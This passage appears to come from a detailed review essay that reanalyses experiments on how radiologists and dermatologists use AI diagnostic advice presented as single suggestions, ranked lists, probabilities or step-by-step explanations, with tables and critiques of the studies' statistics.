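The researchers gave GPT-4 each description with its images and one of three prompts: diagnose the patient, list and explain possible diagnoses, or diagnose and explain step by step. They showed its answers unedited, including the mistakes.

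| Group | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Single suggestion | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 30 | 13 of 20 (first item), 16 of 20 (any item) | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain-of-thought explanation | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The chain-of-thought group also beat the single-suggestion group by 7.2 points (P = 0.040) and the list group by 9.7 (P = 0.004). The single-suggestion group was 2.5 points ahead of the list group. The intervals in the table imply a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way for this difference, so the true value could be anywhere from 9 points in favour of the single suggestion to 4 in favour of the list. The researchers would have needed roughly 350 radiologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting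 a difference of 2.5 points.

The order of the formats stayed the same when radiologists with a subspecialty diagnosed cases from their own field. They gained 3.7 points with the list, 7.9 with the single suggestion and 13.0 with the chain-of-thought explanation, and only the last gain was statistically significant. Lack of specialist knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the list helped so little. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a survey of their preferences would not have shown which one they diagnosed best with.

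The five-item list was also longer than it needed to be. Whenever it included the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis was first or second, so a list of two would have been just as accurate.

### The uveal melanoma example

Spitzer and colleagues illustrate the formats with the case of a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years. She came to an emergency department after four days of pain and inflammation in that eye. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many more in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormally dense patches in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented middle layer of the eye.

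GPT-4's single suggestion was metastatic cancer that probably began in the right eye, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma". The choroid is part of the uvea, so the suggestion included the correct answer, though hedged. The chain-of-thought explanation gave metastatic ocular melanoma without hedging. This diagnosis was sensibly based on the long-standing blindness, the mass and the pattern of spread. The explanation also listed the removal of the eye under the heading of pathological confirmation, although the case description included no tissue result.

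The list consisted of metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor (an inflammation), orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. It did not include melanoma, which is not a carcinoma. GPT-4's output also raised the possibility that the mass in the eye had spread there from elsewhere, when the cancer had actually spread from the eye.

A radiologist who trusted the list would have misdiagnosed this patient, whereas the chain-of-thought explanation gave the correct diagnosis. But a list could just as easily have put ocular melanoma first. The example shows that GPT-4 gave different answers to different prompts, but it can't show how radiologists would react to the same answer in different formats.

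### Adherence to right and wrong advice

The main evidence that lists cause harm is how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The researchers judged separately whether GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were correct, which gives four combinations. For the list, they say they counted a match with the first item.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
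|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain-of-thought explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists overruled about 70% of wrong diagnoses in the single-suggestion and chain-of-thought groups, but only 20% to 37% in the list group. Spitzer and colleagues interpret this as automation bias. The difference is large, but the wrong advice did not concern the same patients in each group. GPT-4's single suggestion was wrong in five cases, its chain-of-thought diagnosis in four and the first item of its list in seven. If the patients had been the same, the difference would be the most important finding of the experiment.

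There is also a problem with how the researchers classified the lists. The "wrong" lists in the table are probably the four that did not contain the correct diagnosis at all. Thirty radiologists in the list group answered every case, so each percentage has to correspond to a whole number of answers. If a list counted as right only when its first item was correct, there were 13 right lists, and no division of 13 cases between right and wrong explanations can produce both 87.7% and 75.0%. Sixteen cases, the number of lists that had the correct diagnosis anywhere, can produce both if they divide into ten and six (263 of 300 answers and 135 of 180). In one regression, the researchers also treat the list and the chain-of-thought diagnosis as equally accurate, which is true only if a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list counts.

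The 63.3% and 80.0% would then come from 120 answers to four cases in which GPT-4 had named five diseases without including the right one. Such cases are likely to be hard for people too. They also can't show whether radiologists notice a correct diagnosis lower down a list, because none of these lists contained one.

The article also doesn't report how often the radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses in these cases, so it's unclear how much of the agreement the list caused. They may have given them too, just as the physicians studied by Cusacovich and colleagues often matched wrong suggestions that they never saw. For example, a radiologist who reads about masses in the liver, lymph nodes and spine might well write "metastatic carcinoma" unprompted.

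Overruling wrong advice usually did not lead to the right diagnosis either. The advice was wrong in 20% of assessments. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have scored below 80%. Its members gave the right answer in about 74% of all assessments by accepting right advice, which leaves less than 6% for correct answers after wrong advice. They overruled wrong advice 70% of the time but found the correct diagnosis less than a third of the time, so more than half of these overrulings must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

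### Does a list narrow what radiologists consider?

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a chain-of-thought explanation leaves radiologists free to look for alternatives once they spot a flaw, whereas a list of five diagnoses makes the search seem complete. LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the study, says that a list can give the impression that it covers every possibility. The article cites the fault-tree experiments as evidence that this illusion grows with the number of options, but those experiments did not test that.

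The account also misdescribes the lists. GPT-4 gave a short justification for every item, but the article's discussion says that lists, unlike chain-of-thought explanations, enumerate options "without providing explicit reasoning for each", and LMU Munich refers to "unelaborated lists". In the melanoma case, GPT-4 explained why lymphoma was unlikely to involve the liver and spine so extensively and why sarcoidosis did not fit the bone findings. Radiologists in the list group had slightly more text to read than those in the chain-of-thought group, including arguments against most of the diagnoses. Of the formats in the experiment, the list came closest to providing the counter-evidence that Miller recommends.

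The reported adherence is to the first item, so even if the list did cause the errors, the cause may have been anchoring on the top diagnosis rather than narrowing. Radiologists who seriously considered five wrong diagnoses and dismissed all others would spread their answers over the five, whereas those who anchored would write down the first. The distinction affects the remedy, since a list with better options would help with narrowing and an unranked one with anchoring.

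The three cases with the correct diagnosis in second place are the best test of whether the list was useful, since radiologists could be right by choosing an alternative that GPT-4 had supplied. The article does not report how many did so. Spitzer and colleagues have made the de-identified answers public, so anyone can compare the list group's 90 answers to these cases with the unaided group's answers. If many radiologists in the list group chose the second item and few unaided ones thought of it, the list worked as intended in these cases. If the list group mostly wrote down the first item, they neglected a correct alternative, which narrowing can't explain because the alternative was on the list.

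### How much of the difference comes from GPT-4's accuracy

The advantage of the chain-of-thought explanation over the single suggestion is easier to analyze because both contained one diagnosis. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of answers.

| | Single suggestion | Chain-of-thought explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
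| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |
| Accepted right diagnoses as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |

The figures in the last row differ by 7.2 percentage points, which is the entire gap in accuracy between the two groups. About 4.6 of those points come from the one extra case that GPT-4 got right when it reasoned step by step. The other 2.6 come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often. Better error detection explains none of the gap, and the chain-of-thought group accepted wrong diagnoses slightly more often. This calculation assumes that accepting a correct diagnosis always counted as a correct answer, which seems safe.

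Radiologists who saw a correct diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation accepted it about as often when the explanation contained errors as when it didn't. The article itself reports that the correctness of explanations had a limited effect on adherence, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that radiologists did better because they could check the reasoning.

Comparing the list with the other formats at equal accuracy is harder. The researchers tried to do this by keeping only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. The list group was right in 95.83% of these cases, the chain-of-thought group in 94.02%, the single-suggestion group in 89.58% and the group without AI in 77.60%.

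The sentence reporting these results is garbled and gives both 89.58% and 77.60% for the single suggestion. Only 89.58% fits the other data. The percentages correspond to eight cases, and the list group made only ten errors in 240 answers, so GPT-4's advice was almost certainly correct in all eight. A score of 77.60% would mean that the single-suggestion group rejected correct advice 43 times in these cases alone, but it did so only 40 times in the whole experiment.

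The advice was right in all eight cases, and the alternatives on the list did not draw radiologists away from it, although the experiments by Redelmeier and colleagues gave reason to expect that they would. The list group did six points better than the single-suggestion group, but with eight cases and so few radiologists, this may be chance. Because the advice was never wrong, the comparison can't show which format makes errors easier to catch, and it is narrower than the researchers intended.

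Subtracting these eight cases from the overall results leaves 12. Compared with the group without AI, the chain-of-thought group was about 9 points more accurate in these 12 cases, the single-suggestion group was equally accurate, and the list group was about 8 points less accurate. The content of the advice also differed in these cases. GPT-4's chain-of-thought diagnosis was right in eight of the 12 and its single suggestion in seven, while its list had the correct diagnosis in first place in perhaps as few as five. The 17-point gap between the list and chain-of-thought groups equals about two cases out of 12. Three cases with the correct diagnosis in second place could produce that gap if most radiologists settled for the first item.

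### The adjusted analyses

The researchers also used regression to adjust for differences in GPT-4's accuracy. With the correctness of its diagnoses and explanations held constant, the odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with a chain-of-thought explanation as with a single suggestion, and 2.8 times as high as with a list. These are the strongest figures against the list, but the comparison still isn't equal. The four or five cases that GPT-4 got wrong in one format differed from those it got wrong in another, and some were surely harder, which statistical adjustment can't correct.

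The result for the list also depends on what counted as a correct list. If the diagnosis could appear anywhere in the list, the regression counted the list as right in 16 cases, and each time radiologists passed over a correct second item, that counted against the format. This is a fair way to judge whether clinicians get the full benefit of a list, but it isn't evidence that they trust wrong advice more when it comes as a list.

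In another regression, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience, expertise and computer skills, the chain-of-thought group's gain over no AI rose to 15.1 points. The article describes two further differences, 7.0 and 3.9 points, as the chain-of-thought explanation's advantage over the single suggestion and the list, respectively. Neither was significant. They look more like the gains of the single suggestion and the list over no AI, since they follow the same pattern as the unadjusted gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points. If so, the chain-of-thought explanation kept a lead of about 11 points over the list after adjustment, whereas the article's description would mean that most of its lead disappeared.

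A third analysis adjusted for decision time and for the length of both GPT-4's texts and the radiologists' answers. In this analysis, the list group did 4.8 points worse than the group without AI, a significant difference. This is weak evidence of harm. Everyone in a group read the same 20 texts, so the length of the advice is almost inseparable from its format. Adjusting for decision time and answer length is also a problem because the advice may have changed them. If a list makes radiologists slower, and slowing down affects their accuracy, adjusting for time removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

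### Small groups, few cases and an old model

The article's main figure uses one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and roughly halve the P value when the difference lies that way. The P values above for the overall comparisons come from a regression with two-sided tests, so this weakness doesn't affect them. But four groups allow six comparisons, and a simple correction for that number would require a P value below about 0.008. The chain-of-thought explanation's advantages over no AI and over the list meet that threshold, but its advantage over the single suggestion (P = 0.040) does not.

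Dropouts may also have biased the comparison. Of the 156 physicians who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. The article does not report these exclusions by group, and the final groups ranged from 23 to 30 physicians. If the longer texts led less patient radiologists to quit, those who finished them may have been more careful readers than the members of the other groups.

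The number of cases was also small. There were twenty, so each accounts for five percentage points of GPT-4's accuracy. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, which introduces some randomness. It might have put a different diagnosis first in one or two cases if asked again, enough to erase the difference in accuracy between the single suggestion and the top of the list. Solving this problem would take more cases or several generated answers for each case, rather than more radiologists.

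The printed dates of the experiment, 21 November to 1 December 2025, can't be right, because *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025), a preprint dated March 2025, had already reported the same 2,020 assessments and gains. The ethics approval has a 2024 number, so the data probably date from late 2024. GPT-4 was old by the time the article appeared in April 2026, and today's models are much stronger.

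A stronger model would change the comparison in ways that are hard to predict. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may become more suitable as accuracy rises, because over-reliance matters less when the advice is usually right. That is true, but when the first diagnosis is more accurate, the other four also add less.

Even a recent model can be inaccurate if it receives poor information. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which GPT-5 reached 76% accuracy from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o reached only 27% from the images themselves. Both the model and the input differed, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. It suggests that accuracy in the clinic will depend partly on who describes the scan.

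Trainees facing difficult scans might gain more from a list than the experienced radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did. The eight easiest of that study's 20 cases had the lowest possible difficulty rating. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* covers another study, in which a language model generated differentials for MRI scans. Its researchers expected little benefit in routine cases that radiologists diagnose quickly and confidently.

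### Other evidence on step-by-step reasoning

Several other experiments give reason to doubt that the chain-of-thought explanation helps clinicians recognize errors, because they found that written reasoning has the opposite effect. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with the help of an imperfect AI, and explanations in plain language led them to rely on it too much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested reasoning traces, in which a language model writes out its steps, on people who could not check the answers. The traces made them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. This result may not fully apply to radiologists, who can check an answer against the scan.

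*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to the clinical question. Physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and made a third attempt after reading its chain of thought. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or became worse, and reading the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The confidence intervals are very wide, and the physicians had already committed to a diagnosis twice before they saw any reasoning, whereas those in the radiology experiment saw it from the start.

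None of these studies included a list, and no independent team appears to have repeated the radiology experiment. A repeat could keep the leading diagnosis identical in every group and separately vary whether four alternatives follow it and whether GPT-4's successor gives step-by-step reasoning or only a brief reason. Spitzer and colleagues changed both at once when they compared a list with a chain-of-thought explanation. They had no group that received step-by-step reasoning about several diagnoses, which is how a careful radiologist would normally explain a difficult scan to a colleague.

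## Dermatology experiments with probabilities, short lists and single suggestions

Experiments in dermatology have been larger than those in radiology, and most use image classifiers, which avoid the problem Spitzer and colleagues had with GPT-4's changing answers. However, no team seems to have shown one group of clinicians a list and another group only the top diagnosis from that list. The evidence on format comes from separate experiments in which clinicians saw probabilities for seven diagnoses, a short list, or a single diagnosis that they could add to their own list.

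### Seven probabilities or one number

In an experiment reported in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people from 41 countries diagnosed pigmented skin lesions from magnified photographs. They included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. For each image they chose one of seven diagnoses. Three counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a category combining actinic keratosis with very early carcinoma. The other four were benign: moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (firm, harmless nodules) and vascular lesions.

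The raters worked through batches of 28 images, four for each diagnosis. They diagnosed every image unaided and then again with one of four kinds of support.

| Support | Accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 5.6 seconds |
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
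| Similar images with known diagnoses, four for each of the seven | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

The multiclass probabilities raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). Raters who saw a malignancy figure or similar images also looked at the image twice but did not improve, so a second look can't explain the gain. Raters took slightly less time with seven probabilities than with one malignancy figure, so a list of a few short labels with numbers need not be slow to read. Similar images were slow to use, and raters opened fewer of them as the test went on.

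The list's advantage in these results may not hold against a single suggestion, which names a disease as the malignancy figure did not. An invented lesion might have these probabilities: melanoma 45%, mole 30%, benign keratosis 14%, actinic keratosis 6%, basal cell carcinoma 3%, and 1% each for dermatofibroma and vascular lesion. The malignant categories add up to 54%. A rater who sees only that figure does not learn that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis and gets no help in telling it from basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the support should suit the task, and that a malignancy figure might still help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy.

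A controlled comparison would have needed a group that saw only the top diagnosis and its probability, such as "melanoma, 45%". That group might have done just as well, since copying the top diagnosis would have been enough to produce the whole gain. Raters who saw the full display scored 77.0%. The classifier's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7%, and each batch contained equal numbers of all seven, so a rater who always copied the top diagnosis would have scored about 77.7%.

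*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result with a newer model, PanDerm. The study used the same test images and seven diagnoses, and Tschandl was on the team, so it is not a fully independent replication. The accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw PanDerm's probabilities, and PanDerm alone scored 81%. The clinicians' accuracy on melanoma rose from 69% to 83%.

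### Which diagnoses raters switched to

Tschandl and colleagues also recorded where the classifier had ranked the raters' final diagnoses. Raters' initial answers differed from the top-ranked diagnosis 1,313 times, and raters switched to it 685 times (52%). When they changed their answers, they almost always chose the top-ranked diagnosis rather than the second or third.

The lower items therefore gave raters few new ideas, but they may have helped raters decide whether to keep their own diagnosis. When raters kept a diagnosis that the classifier had not ranked first, it was usually ranked second or third. A dermatologist who thinks the invented lesion is a mole and sees melanoma at 45% and mole at 30% learns that her diagnosis is a serious candidate. If the screen showed only melanoma, she could not tell whether mole came second or last. Multiclass probabilities can thus make a clinician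 more willing to overrule the AI in some cases and less willing in others.

Some of this pattern would arise even if raters ignored the ranking. Lesions that look alike to a classifier often look alike to people, so a rater's initial diagnosis will often match the classifier's second choice. The evidence that raters paid attention to the probabilities is better, because they were more likely to give up their own diagnosis when its probability was far below that of the top diagnosis than when the two were close.

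Weighing the probabilities in this way did not make the raters more accurate than the classifier. When a person and a model are equally accurate, the person must correct the model's errors as often as they replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Raters who kept their own diagnosis because the classifier ranked it a close second therefore seem to have been wrong about as often as they were right.

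### Experience and confidence

Raters with less than a year's experience changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases after seeing the probabilities, while those with more than ten years' experience did so in 14.7%. The less experienced gained more on average, but the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). Yan and colleagues found a clearer gradient, with gains of 17 points for clinicians with low competence, 12 for those with medium competence and 6 for those with high competence.

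Confidence also mattered. Tschandl and colleagues did not measure it directly, so they treated quick answers as confident ones. Raters of all levels changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of their unconfident ones. The most experienced group gained 13.4 points on images where they were unsure and nothing on those where they were confident (−0.7 points, interval −6.8 to 5.4). When the AI's top-ranked diagnosis contradicted their own, they switched 29.8% of the time if confident and 53.9% if not. The least experienced raters tended to accept the AI's diagnosis even when they were confident in their own.

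Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts should ignore the AI, or not consult it, when they are sure of their diagnosis. The averages reasonably support this, but only 15 raters were in the most experienced group. The interval is wide enough to include a gain of five points, which would be valuable in diagnosing skin cancer.

A smaller test with real patients suggests that the probabilities can also change treatment decisions. Eight dermatologists and three residents reconsidered lesions they had examined in person months before, without being told that the patients were their own. After seeing the probabilities, they named the correct diagnosis in 75.0% of cases, up from 55.6%. They also switched from cutting out the lesion to monitoring it in seven of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and they would have left no more malignant lesions in place than before. The test had no comparison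 group that reconsidered its cases without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the cases.

### Falsified probabilities

In a follow-up experiment with 155 raters, Tschandl and colleagues falsified some of the probabilities. Where the classifier had ranked the correct diagnosis first, they rearranged the figures to put a random wrong diagnosis on top. The median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5% with genuine probabilities and fell by 6.3% with falsified ones. Raters at every level of experience did worse with the falsified probabilities than they did alone.

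The display always included all seven diagnoses, so raters could still see the correct one, but this did not keep them from being misled. The test was hard because swapping the top probability with that of a random other diagnosis usually leaves the correct diagnosis near zero. Raters therefore saw a confident mistake rather than a close second place for the correct diagnosis, which is where a list would have had its best chance to help. The test was easier in another respect, because a random wrong diagnosis is often implausible, while a classifier's own mistakes tend to be more believable. Few dermatologists, for example, would accept that an ordinary brown mole is a vascular lesion.

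A loss of 6.3% may also sound smaller than it is, because wrong advice can only reduce accuracy in cases that a rater would otherwise have got right. If these raters were about as accurate unaided as those in the main experiment, they lost roughly one in ten of their correct diagnoses. The researchers did not test a falsified single suggestion for comparison, so the other six probabilities may have reduced the harm or added to it.

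### Short lists drawn from many diseases

A program that distinguishes seven diagnoses can show them all, but general practitioners see hundreds of skin diseases, so a program for them has to shorten the list. *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Jain, Way and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool developed at Google that showed at most five conditions and left out any with a low score.

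Forty clinicians used the tool on 1,048 cases from teledermatology, in which doctors diagnose from photographs and a written history. Primary care physicians agreed with a panel of dermatologists in 58% of cases with the tool and 48% without it. For nurse practitioners, the figures were 58% and 46%. Dermatologists can share a mistake, so agreement with a panel is not quite the same as accuracy, but it is a reasonable standard for clinicians who would otherwise refer the patient to a dermatologist.

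The gains of 10 and 12 points are similar to those from seven probabilities. They were measured against showing no list, so only results split by the rank of the correct condition could show how much the lower items contributed. A single suggestion would have helped clinicians just as much if they improved only when the correct condition came first, but not if they also improved when it was third or fourth.

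Yan and colleagues also tested a short list in a second experiment. Thirty-seven readers, including dermatologists, trainees, general practitioners and a nurse, gave their top three diagnoses for photographs of 128 skin conditions, with and without PanDerm's own top three. The correct diagnosis was among the readers' three in 63.4% of cases with PanDerm's help and 54% without it. The score for their first diagnosis improved less clearly, from 2.83 to 3.08 on a scale from 1 (badly wrong) to 4 (exactly right). Generalists revised 28.6% of their diagnoses, and the dermatology group revised 12.9%.

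PanDerm alone scored 3.6 on that scale, so the readers would have done much better by copying its first diagnosis. The table shows how much the gap between clinicians and the model narrowed in each experiment.

| Experiment | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues, seven probabilities | 63.6% | 77.0% | About 77.7% | 95% |
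| Yan and colleagues, seven probabilities | 69% | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| Yan and colleagues, three of 128 conditions | 2.83 points | 3.08 points | 3.6 points | 32% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to clinicians following the AI's recommendations selectively rather than blindly, which they regard as a healthy balance. In these cases, being selective made the first diagnosis worse. The length of the list may not be the reason. Readers who know that the answer is one of seven have little reason to look beyond the display, but with 128 possible conditions they can easily believe that the model has missed the right one. The types of photograph and the scoring also differed.

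Other dermatology studies have used lists of different lengths, usually without varying the length within a study. According to the 2024 systematic review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, Muñoz-López and colleagues used a list of the top three diagnoses for teledermatology patients in Chile. In the Catalan study *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis* (2023), eleven general practitioners wrote down their own top three diagnoses for patients at their practices, then looked at the model's top five and said whether it had helped. Doctors' opinions about whether a model helped are a poor guide to format, as the radiologists' ratings in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues showed.

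### One suggestion added to the doctor's own list

An AI can also add a single diagnosis to a list that the doctor has already written. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, among others. Each participant looked at one photograph at a time, with no patient history, and typed up to three diagnoses. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight, including eczema, Lyme disease and secondary syphilis.

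If the AI's diagnosis was already among the doctor's three, nothing further happened. Otherwise the website displayed it with buttons to put it first, add it to the list, or leave the list as it was. The website then revealed the correct answer, so doctors could gradually learn how far to trust the AI. Some doctors worked with a classifier that was right 47% of the time. Others worked with a version that was right 84% of the time because the researchers had replaced many of its wrong answers with correct ones.

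In a related experiment that Groh also worked on, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians entered their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. They saw one AI diagnosis per photograph, with the model's confidence in it, and about 79% of the AI's diagnoses were correct. In both experiments, the AI's single suggestion raised the share of participants' lists that contained the correct diagnosis far more than the share that ranked it first.

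| Doctors | Correct diagnosis first, without and with AI | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (Groh and colleagues) | 27% → 36% | 37% → 60% |
| Primary care physicians (Groh and colleagues) | 13% → 22% | 17% → 47% |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% → 33.0% | 16.1% → 59.6% |

The figures from Groh and colleagues are for the eight main diseases and the 47% classifier. Assisted lists could contain four diagnoses and unassisted lists only three, but the extra place made little difference. When the researchers let the suggestion replace the doctor's third diagnosis, the lists still contained the correct answer 59% of the time for dermatologists and 46% for primary care physicians.

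The website showed only suggestions that the doctor had not already listed, so every gain in the last column for Groh and colleagues represents a correct diagnosis that the doctor had left out and then accepted. Primary care physicians gained 30 points in that column but only 9 for their first diagnosis, so they put roughly a third of these diagnoses first. Dermatologists did so with about 40%. The AI's advice therefore looks much more successful when a correct diagnosis counts anywhere on the list than when it counts only in first place.

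If the doctors had always put the AI's suggestion first, their leading diagnosis would have been right in about 47% of cases. Neither group came close, and primary care physicians reached only about 31% even with the 84% classifier. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, by contrast, raters matched the model. Writing down three diagnoses beforehand may have committed the doctors to them. The open-ended task probably also made them less sure of an unfamiliar suggestion than raters were when choosing from seven familiar options.

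On the 236 photographs for which both versions of the AI gave the same diagnosis, dermatologists accepted the suggestion in some form 40% of the time if they had been working with the less accurate version and 47% if they had been working with the more accurate one. Among primary care physicians, the figures were 54% and 61%. Since the suggestions were the same, the doctors' willingness to accept them must have depended on how reliable the AI had been on other images.

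The order of the buttons mattered even more. The option to put the suggestion first was at the top for some participants and at the bottom for others. Moving it to the bottom did not change how many suggestions doctors accepted, but they put 9 percentage points fewer in first place. As a result, the leading diagnosis was right 12 percentage points less often among dermatologists and 7 points less often among primary care physicians. These effects are about as large as the gain from having the AI. A researcher who compared a list with a single suggestion on slightly different screen layouts could mistake the effect of the layout for an effect of the format.

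#### Wrong suggestions and low starting points

When the AI's suggestions were wrong in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by only 1.2 points in both groups, which may be due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. Xu and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy and describe primary care physicians as resilient to the AI's mistakes.

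Resilience is only part of the explanation. The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues were right about 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate. Accuracy also does not capture the error a doctor makes by swapping one wrong diagnosis for another. Groh and colleagues did count these swaps. When a doctor's three diagnoses and the suggestion were all wrong, dermatologists made the suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care physicians did so 14% of the time. These rates of commission error are still low but well above the 2% one would estimate from lost correct diagnoses alone.

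Adding a suggestion also lengthens the list, which might lead to more unnecessary tests. The average number of wrong diagnoses per list rose only from 1.40 to 1.58 for dermatologists and from 1.55 to 1.72 for primary care physicians. Correct diagnoses increased more because the AI's suggestions were right more often than the doctors' own second and third choices. As a result, precision rose from about 21% to 28% for dermatologists and from about 10% to 21% for primary care physicians.

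Doctors must still be able to judge the AI's suggestion. The 47% classifier was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, yet its help widened the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues think that these doctors knew less about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin. The gap did not widen for dermatologists. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which used a more accurate AI, the gap shrank from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points, though neither figure was statistically significant.

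#### The same suggestion with different explanations

Xu and colleagues kept the AI's diagnosis the same and varied the explanation, which Spitzer and colleagues had not managed to do in radiology. Some physicians saw only the diagnosis and the confidence figure. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the classifier, three similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V had no part in choosing the diagnosis.

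The plain suggestion helped physicians most. The written explanation helped them least, raising first-diagnosis accuracy by 17.7 points, about eight points less than the plain suggestion. That difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a persuasive rationale is what makes a single suggestion useful to doctors. With the written explanation, however, physicians' confidence corresponded more closely to whether they were right.

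Half the participants saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and the other half saw it afterwards. The order did not affect final accuracy, but Xu and colleagues report that more physicians became "deferential" when a written explanation came first. The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before consulting the AI.

Their measure of deference is weak, however. It counts as deferential any physician who was right only when the AI was right, and each physician saw only two or three images with wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI and had the average unaided accuracy of 11.5% would still have a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of those images wrong. The finding that deferential physicians were less accurate unaided has the same weakness, since a less accurate physician is more likely to meet the definition whatever the AI shows.

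### Lay people with a list from dermatologists

In every experiment with clinicians, the AI sometimes missed the correct diagnosis, so these experiments can't show how much people would miss if it never did. An experiment with members of the public comes closer to showing this. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes how 2,345 people looked at other patients' photographs and medical histories and imagined that the conditions were their own. One group used web searches or their usual tools. A second group used an AI tool that showed three to seven possible conditions as cards, each with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. A third group used the same screen, but a panel of dermatologists chose the conditions on the cards. Participants were not told whether their list came from the AI or the dermatologists.

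Participants could name a condition or decline to. An answer counted as correct if it matched the dermatologists' differential. ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) gives the exact percentages for the 11,725 answers, which can be used to calculate how often participants named a condition that didn't match.

| Tool | Correct name | Other name | No name |
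|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and similar tools | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| List from the AI | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| List from dermatologists | 36% | 26% | 38% |

Both lists made people much more willing to name a condition. With the AI's list, people gave more correct names than with web search, but also more wrong ones. With the dermatologists' list, wrong names became less common, but people still gave a correct name in only 36% of cases. The summary in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) presents the 36% as the dermatologists' own performance, but it is the performance of lay people who had the dermatologists' answers in front of them.

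The 26% who gave a wrong name despite a correct list are hard to explain. Under the scoring rule Sayres and Liu describe, copying the name from any card should have counted as correct. Perhaps these people preferred their own idea or described the condition too vaguely, or perhaps the scoring was stricter than described. Doctors would surely recognize more of the conditions. Even so, the result shows that people can be given an accurate list and still answer wrongly when they have little basis for choosing among its items.

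Lay people seem to rely on pictures to choose among suggested conditions. In an earlier study that Sayres and Liu also describe, 110 people with skin problems of their own used a similar app just before seeing a clinician. They mostly compared the textbook pictures with their own skin, so they could pass over the right condition if its picture showed a different skin tone or a milder case.

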